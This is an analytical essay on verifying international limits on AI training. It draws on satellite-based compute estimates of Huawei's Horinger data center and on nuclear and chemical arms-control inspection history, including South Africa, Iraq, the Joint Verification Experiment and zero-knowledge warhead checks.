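Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how much outsiders can learn about a site without access to it. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes an estimate by the research group Epoch AI, based mainly on satellite images. AI chips produce a lot of heat, so Epoch AI counted and measured the cooling units at each building to estimate how much power the equipment inside could use. It excluded one zone that had too few cooling towers for AI chips. Water vapor and moving fans suggested which of the remaining buildings were running, and records of Huawei's chip sales suggested which chips were in them.

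The result was computing power equal to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world. The estimate is precise enough to show that Horinger has far less computing power than Colossus 2, but not to show that no training run is hidden there. The difference between the two ends of the interval is enough computing power to complete about 33 training runs of 10²⁵ operations each in 90 days at 40% utilization. The images also can't show whether the chips are training a model or answering customers.

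Finding every site is harder than measuring a known one. The Ascend 910C is Huawei's main AI chip in China, and by August Horinger had used only about 11% of the number Epoch AI thinks Huawei had sold. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), whose firm sells its own estimate of China's total data center capacity, report in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that published estimates differ 15-fold.

Power use doesn't identify the smaller data centers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that a steady load of 10 megawatts is visible to the electric utility but looks much like that of a paper mill or a large hospital, and that an owner could generate power off the grid. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's equipment at 170 megawatts. At that site's ratio of computing power to electricity, 10 megawatts could run the equivalent of about 4,800 H100s, which would complete a training run of 10²⁵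 operations in about two months. A foreign government could therefore track a rival's overall capacity by satellite and still miss the run it was worried about. To rule out a hidden run of that size, it would need the rival's cooperation or good spies.

### Verification as a condition for slowing down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for AI development to slow down. Anthropic has said it expects it would slow or temporarily pause its own work if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. The company says a credible pause would require several developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with rules on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. It considers the problem harder than earlier arms control because training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos."

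A skeptic should give Anthropic's promise little weight for now. Nobody can yet verify a pause, so the promise's condition can't be met and Anthropic doesn't have to do anything. Funding verification research, or letting inspectors test these methods in its own data centers, would be better evidence that Anthropic intends to keep the promise. A rival might also suspect that Anthropic wants a pause to preserve its lead, although a pause could equally give competitors time to catch up.

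Two plans with broader goals include independent checks on AI, but neither would by itself reveal a hidden training run. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said in November that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an agreement on human control of AI that includes independent checks. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Huawei, set out shared research priorities after a meeting in Singapore in May. They want secure access for independent evaluators and think that coalitions usually handle global AI risks better than single companies or countries.

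The most demanding proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴. Runs above 10²² would need approval and monitoring, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored site. At 40% utilization, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

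People who reject such a ban could still want the means to verify one. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue for first building an "off switch", the technical and legal ability to halt development, and deciding later whether to use it. Building it early makes sense even for someone who thinks a halt will probably be unnecessary, because the equipment would take years to develop and a crisis might not leave that much time. The off switch would also give governments a power that some might misuse.

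### Cost, espionage and small computations

Cost is probably the easiest objection to answer. Inspectors could attach sensors to existing chips instead of replacing every chip, which would be extremely expensive. They might need only one sensor per rack of servers if they accepted larger errors. Interviews and random inspections would cost little compared with a data center like Horinger, which Epoch AI estimates cost $6.4 billion. Research has received little money so far. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading family of hardware designs.

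Espionage is a more serious objection, since a sensor could secretly copy a model's weights or sabotage the chips. Both sides could agree on a simple design, keep the sensors off the internet and take apart a random sample of them. They could analyze the sensor data on a "trusted cluster", a small set of computers that the inspectors supply and secure while the developer controls everything that leaves the building. If the only output is "compliant" or "not compliant", very little can leak, but the inspectors can't follow up on anything odd. If they are allowed to follow up, they will learn secrets. AI inspectors might avoid this trade-off because their owners could erase their memories afterward, but both sides would then have to trust the AI.

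The hardest objection to answer is that dangerous progress may not need much computing power. As algorithms improve, developers can train an equally capable model with a smaller run, so a fixed limit on run size protects less each year. A little extra training could also make an existing model more dangerous. Scher and colleagues respond by proposing a low limit and restrictions on some AI research. But research can be done with a few chips or a whiteboard, so a ban on it would be much harder to verify than a ban on large runs. It would also limit what scientists may study.

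Baker and colleagues doubt that anyone can permanently prevent a given ability from spreading. Their more modest proposal is to use verification to watch the most advanced projects, so that the world has time to prepare before others catch up. This would help a government that fears a rival's secret giant project much more than one that fears a small team with a clever idea, or a company that finished training a dangerous model before the inspectors arrived and is now using it in-house.

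## How states have convinced hostile states about weapons

Governments have negotiated since the 1920s over how to check each other's weapons, and some have had to persuade rivals who expected them to lie. South Africa and Iraq each had to show that there were no nuclear weapons anywhere in the country. Both claims were true by 2003, but only South Africa convinced the governments it most needed to convince.

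### South Africa opens its records

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs and had begun a seventh when its government ended the program in 1989. Workers took the bombs apart and melted down the highly enriched uranium. In September 1991 the country accepted full inspections by the IAEA, and in October it gave the agency a list of its nuclear material.

South Africa's list did not mention its bombs, and neither did the IAEA's first report on the country a year later, according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. Inspectors had wondered why the country had so much enriched uranium in metal form, but they kept their suspicions to themselves, according to Forden (2018) in *Designing Denuclearization Regimes*. South Africa had no duty to explain what the uranium had been for. A developer could similarly give a correct list of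 its chips without mentioning what it had trained on them.

President F. W. de Klerk announced the program on March 24, 1993. Officials had finished destroying its documents the day before, as IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) records. The inspectors therefore never saw an intact bomb or most of the design papers, and had to reconstruct the program from what remained:

- Thousands of operating records from the enrichment plant let them estimate how much weapons-grade uranium it could have made. The estimate was consistent with the declared amount.
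- Transfer records showed that all the weapons-grade uranium sent to the bomb makers had come back.
- Log books described how workers had built each device, and the identification numbers on surviving parts matched them.
- South Africa let the inspectors into every site they asked to see, including some it had not listed. They also watched workers fill two test shafts in the Kalahari desert with sand and concrete.

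A government hiding one bomb's worth of uranium would have had to falsify the plant's daily logs, the transfer records and the physical evidence so that they all still matched. Forden calls the result of such cross-checking a "coherent technical picture" and thinks it would probably be impossible to counterfeit if inspectors compared enough sources. The records still had gaps, such as how much natural and depleted uranium went into experimental devices, and the IAEA did not conclude until 2010 that all of the country's nuclear material was accounted for.

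South Africa also kept some secrets. The inspectors agreed not to investigate its foreign suppliers or the military systems that would have delivered the bombs. Kelley, an American weapons engineer who inspected both countries, recalls in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) that these limits did not hinder the inspections. Checking the weapons program took about 30 person-days in the field, and checking the uranium took hundreds more.

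### Iraq tells the truth too late

Iraq had to accept inspections "anywhere, anytime" after losing the Gulf War in 1991. Its first nuclear declaration was a few paragraphs long and covered only what the IAEA already knew. Within weeks, inspectors found secret facilities and tonnes of undeclared material. That September they raided two office buildings for documents, and Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a parking lot for days before letting them leave with the papers. Nuclear inspectors spent roughly 3,000 person-days in the field between 1991 and 1995.

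They also needed luck. In 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons program, defected to Jordan, and Iraq then handed over many documents it had hidden at a chicken farm. The IAEA used these to describe the program in detail and found no sign that it had ever produced a weapon.

Inspections stopped in 1998 and resumed in late 2002, when Iraq submitted an 11,807-page declaration and, by Kelley's account, cooperated fully on nuclear matters. The United States suspected that Iraq had bought aluminum tubes to enrich uranium. A trading company's files showed that the tubes were for rockets, and other records showed that some suspicious magnets were for loudspeakers. The inspectors copied the companies' hard drives, gave Iraq a sealed duplicate and hashed the contents, so that neither side could change a file unnoticed. The inspectors found no nuclear program. The United States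 invaded anyway in March 2003, and its own search teams later confirmed the inspectors' finding.

| | South Africa | Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| First declaration | Listed the material but not the weapons program | Left out the whole secret program |
| Reason for opening up | Its own government's decision | Defeat in war, then the threat of another |
| Access | Every site requested, with two agreed exclusions | Unlimited on paper, obstructed for years, extensive in 2002–2003 |
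| Evidence lost early | The bombs and most documents | Equipment and buildings that inspectors destroyed before studying them |
| Inspectors' conclusion | Consistent with the declared program | No nuclear program in 2003 |
| Main audience's response | Accepted it | Rejected it |

Outsiders believed South Africa but not Iraq, even though South Africa had burned many of its records. This was partly because each audience had different expectations of what it would see if the country was lying. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) notes that American intelligence agencies judged in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing forbidden weapons, almost entirely on presumption. Iraq was so good at hiding things that a lack of evidence did not surprise them. Finding nothing is very weak evidence that a country has no hidden program if you expect such a program to escape notice.

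That reasoning was sensible in 1991, but by 2003 the inspectors had far more records and better access, so finding nothing should have counted for more. Kelley says that new American analysts were repeating suspicions that inspectors had resolved a decade earlier. He helped lead those inspections and has a reason to defend them, but the search after the invasion supports the inspectors' conclusion about nuclear weapons.

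The two countries' motives also looked different. South Africa volunteered during a political transition that gave it good reasons to give up the bombs. Iraq cooperated while an invasion force assembled nearby, and a government hiding weapons might have done the same. Some officials may not have wanted an answer. According to Kelley, the United States kept pressing the inspectors to say publicly that issues were "unsettled", and chose minor ones that nobody was likely to resolve. A more serious problem was that inspecting empty factories could not rule out plans to restart the programs later. American investigators concluded after the war that Saddam had planned to do this once sanctions ended.

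Developers can apply one of Kelley's lessons now by keeping evidence. When inspectors asked Iraq about a building the inspectors themselves had blown up, the Iraqis replied that the inspectors must have known what it was. A company that deletes an abandoned model and its training logs may later find it just as hard to show what the model was.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept, not findings from seismology, which could not always tell a test from an earthquake. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspections.

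In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but they did not ratify the treaty for 16 years, largely because of arguments over measurement. The United States estimated the size of Soviet explosions from distant earthquake sensors and suspected violations. These estimates depend on how well the rock under the test site carries seismic waves. Seismic magnitude rises by roughly 0.75 for each tenfold increase in an explosion's size, so if the rock under the Soviet site added 0.3 to the magnitude, a legal 150-kiloton test would look like one of about 380 kilotons.

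In the Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The first explosion was in Nevada in August 1988, and the second was at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, that September. The American method used a cable in a hole drilled near the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortened showed how powerful the explosion was. Both countries also recorded seismic waves at a distance, so they could compare estimates based on those waves with the measurements taken near the bomb. *Back to the Future* (Mayhew, 2021) describes the Nevada test as the start of official cooperation between the two countries' weapons laboratories on verifying treaties.

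The experiment showed that on-site measurement worked and that each side could tolerate the other's scientists and equipment at a secret site. It also gave American seismologists a Soviet explosion of known size that they could use to correct their estimates. The two governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty took effect that December. The experiment did not show that either side could catch a hidden test, because both explosions were announced and the hosts were trying to help.

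Miles Brundage cites the nuclear experiment as an inspiration for AI pilots because scientists from both sides had to negotiate the details and then find out whether the method worked. In his plan, companies would run the first pilots, and armies might one day test each other's AI systems to clear up fears about their purpose. Bucknall and Siddiqui (2025) also cite the experiment as a precedent for rivals cooperating on AI safety. In a close equivalent, an American and a Chinese laboratory would each carry out a training run of a size known only to the host, and visitors would try to measure it with compute accounting tools. The visitors should also try to find a run that the host is hiding, a test that the nuclear experiment did not include.

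### Inspecting without learning the secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has to protect trade secrets as well as military secrets. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory. The inspected country has no right to refuse, but it can negotiate what the inspectors see, under rules known as managed access. Staff may put away sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. They may also limit chemical analysis to checking whether particular banned substances are present, so that the inspectors don't learn the recipe of a commercial product. If the country withholds something, it has to make every reasonable effort to settle the concern another way.

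The country can also let inspectors choose a limited number of buildings at random. Suppose they may enter 20 of 100 buildings. If forbidden work is going on in five of the 100, the inspectors have a 68% chance of entering at least one of those five, but if all the work is in one building, the chance is only 20%. Managed access therefore protects secrets but leaves inspectors less certain, and both sides can calculate beforehand how much less.

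Routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention are common, but no country has ever requested a challenge inspection, so that part of the system remains untested. It has also been difficult to verify that countries' declarations are complete. Syria joined in 2013 and declared a stockpile for destruction, but investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin in 2017.

Covering equipment does not work when the secret is the object itself. To confirm that a country is dismantling real warheads, inspectors have to tell them from dummies without learning how to build a warhead. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed "information barriers", machines that would measure a warhead and show only a pass or fail result. Kelley reports that the program was declared a success and then never used, partly because the risk of leaking designs to inspectors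 from non-nuclear countries seemed too great. The inspectors would also have had to trust the electronics.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, proposed a way to avoid recording the secret at all. It applies the idea behind zero-knowledge proofs to a physical object:

1. The inspector picks a warhead at random from those on deployed missiles, where a country is unlikely to keep dummies. This becomes the template.
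2. In private, the host prepares two identical sets of simple neutron detectors. It preloads each detector with a count chosen so that a genuine warhead would bring the total to the same agreed number everywhere.
3. The inspector decides at random which set goes behind the template and which behind the object under test.
4. A beam of neutrons passes through both objects, and the detectors add what they receive to the preloaded counts.
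5. The inspector reads the totals. If the objects match and the host was honest, every detector shows the agreed number, give or take random noise.

Suppose the agreed number is 5,000 and a real warhead lets 2,000 neutrons through at a certain spot. The host preloads 3,000 there, and the inspector sees about 5,000 without learning either of those two numbers. If a dummy lacks some of the metal and lets 2,300 through, the total is 5,300. Random noise would typically be about 71, so the difference of 300 stands out.

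A dishonest host could prepare one of the sets to suit the dummy, but it would have to guess where the inspector will put that set. The host has a 50% chance of guessing correctly once and about a 3% chance of doing so five times in a row. Glaser and Goldston later helped demonstrate the method on arrangements of metal cubes, but nobody has used it to verify a treaty.

The protocol resembles checking that the AI model served to customers in June is the one an evaluator tested in March. Like that check, it shows only that the object matches the template, so if the template is a dummy, any dummy that matches it will pass.

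### When transparency exposes weakness

Coe and Vaynman think the need for secrecy explains most failures of arms control. In their model, one state could secretly arm and another wants to stop it. Inspections make cheating easier to catch, but the inspectors also learn things that would help their state in a war. An agreement therefore needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that it endangers the inspected state.

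For example, suppose a state would cheat unless it faced at least a 60% chance of getting caught, but monitoring with more than a 40% chance of catching it would reveal enough to make attacking it worthwhile. No level of monitoring would both deter cheating and avoid inviting an attack, so the two sides arm. If a new sensor lets inspectors reach a 70% chance without learning anything dangerous, a deal becomes possible with monitoring between 60% and 70%. In the model, the two sides could always reach a deal if inspections revealed nothing of military value, however tempting it was to cheat, because the state could open itself up until cheating was sure to be caught.

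Considerable historical evidence supports the theory. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and which spies could count from outside the shipyard. They failed to limit aircraft and armies. Civilian factories could quickly switch to building warplanes, so limiting aircraft would have required inspectors, and Britain feared inspectors would discover how weak its defenses were. In the 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for medium-range missiles, then realized it could not accept them itself. The 1987 treaty succeeded with narrower inspections and a sensor at a missile factory that could detect banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones.

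South Africa fits as well. It had already dismantled its bombs, so it had less to lose from inspections, and the agreed exclusions covered some of its most sensitive remaining secrets. In Iraq, the office that concealed weapons programs also guarded Saddam's life. The United States was trying to overthrow him and reportedly used inspection visits to contact plotters. Iraq therefore had a reason to obstruct inspectors even when it had no weapons to hide. Kelley adds that some UN missile inspectors ruined their organization's reputation by planting sensing devices unrelated to their mandate.

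The theory explains the invasion less well. Coe and Vaynman argue that, without this conflict between transparency and security, Iraq would have opened up completely and avoided the war. But UN teams visited Saddam's palaces in 1998, and in 2003 the nuclear inspectors got the access they needed and reached the right conclusion. Greater openness in the early 1990s might have built more trust, or it might have made no difference to a government that had decided on war. Vaynman argues in a later book that domestic uncertainty from leadership changes or unrest can also make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*. South Africa's transition looks like an example.

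### What carries over to AI

The strongest evidence in South Africa was an accounting of its uranium, which inspectors can weigh and nobody can copy. A developer that deletes a model has no such material to hand over, and a copy may survive on another drive. Chips are more like uranium because inspectors can count them and a company can't easily duplicate them.

AI is also harder to separate from civilian life than missiles are. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) study how cooperation suffers when a technology has both civilian and military uses. Daley draws on their work to place data centers between missile silos, which are easy to recognize, and fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. The same cluster of chips may serve customers, intelligence analysts and the army. An inspector checking the size of a training run could learn how fast the country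 could mobilize its computing power in a crisis.

In most of the older cases, a government owned the secrets and could decide to reveal them. Frontier AI is developed by companies, and Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, warn that these companies can alter global security faster than states can design rules. A treaty would bind governments, which would then have to make companies open their data centers to a foreign rival. The chemical convention is the nearest precedent, but what an AI company can build may change every few months, which is not usually true of a chemical plant.

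Speed may be the largest difference between nuclear and AI verification. South Africa's verification took almost two decades. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country about a year from a bomb, so that others would have time to react. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, thinks some dangerous changes in AI could take hours, minutes or even seconds, though others may take months. Inspectors who discover a forbidden model after someone has copied it are too late to warn anyone before the copying happens.

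Some features of AI would make verification easier. Brundage considers the AI supply chain much easier to monitor than the nuclear one, because TSMC dominates advanced chipmaking and ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. The largest data centers also use so much power that outsiders should be able to count them without permission, as they could battleships in the 1920s. Smaller data centers, like aircraft factories, are harder to count. Brundage expects that tracking the ten largest data centers would be feasible, the top 100 much harder and the top 1,000 harder still.

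An "IAEA for AI" would inspect large data centers and audit the systems in them against shared standards. Brundage supports the idea in a June 2025 essay, and says such a body would need access to the facts and a reputation for neutrality. The real IAEA largely had both, and hardly anyone disputed its main findings, yet Iran was being bombed that month. The United States and Israel still disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, which inspectors can't determine by examining centrifuges. Brundage calls this the "last mile" problem. In AI, it might be whether a company had quietly switched off a safeguard that was slowing its automated research.

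Inspectors also cannot decide what happens to a country that breaks the rules. Lawfare raises a similar objection to the analogy, citing cases that showed the limits of the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart. These are good reasons not to expect too much of such a body, but it could still be useful. Most governments want to prevent AI from escaping control or helping terrorists build biological weapons, so they would all benefit from evidence that their rivals take basic precautions. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) notes that whether an agreement is politically feasible can depend on whether anyone can verify it.

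Daley is more worried that better monitoring could make agreement harder. AI can extract more from the same data, so records that reveal little now might later expose a laboratory's schedule or a country's weaknesses. A government that fears this will share less, which will make its rival less sure that it is complying. Politicians who oppose the deal will use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections. Daley suggests measuring exactly what each monitoring method leaks, and letting the inspected side check what inspectors collected and kept. Even with these safeguards, a country that expects a decisive lead has little reason to warn its rivals.

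A first agreement might have to leave out many sensitive sites. The 2015 Iran deal provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but did not open the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman think Iran might have rejected a deal that included those bases, since inspectors there could have identified targets for a future attack. An AI agreement could likewise cover commercial data centers and exempt military ones, but a skeptic would then have no assurance that an army wasn't secretly training a model on its own chips.

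Tsinghua CISS, a security research center in Beijing, expects mutual transparency about strategic capabilities to be difficult in the near term. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures anyway. A joint measurement exercise would suit that dialogue because the two governments could learn whether the tools work before either made any commitments.
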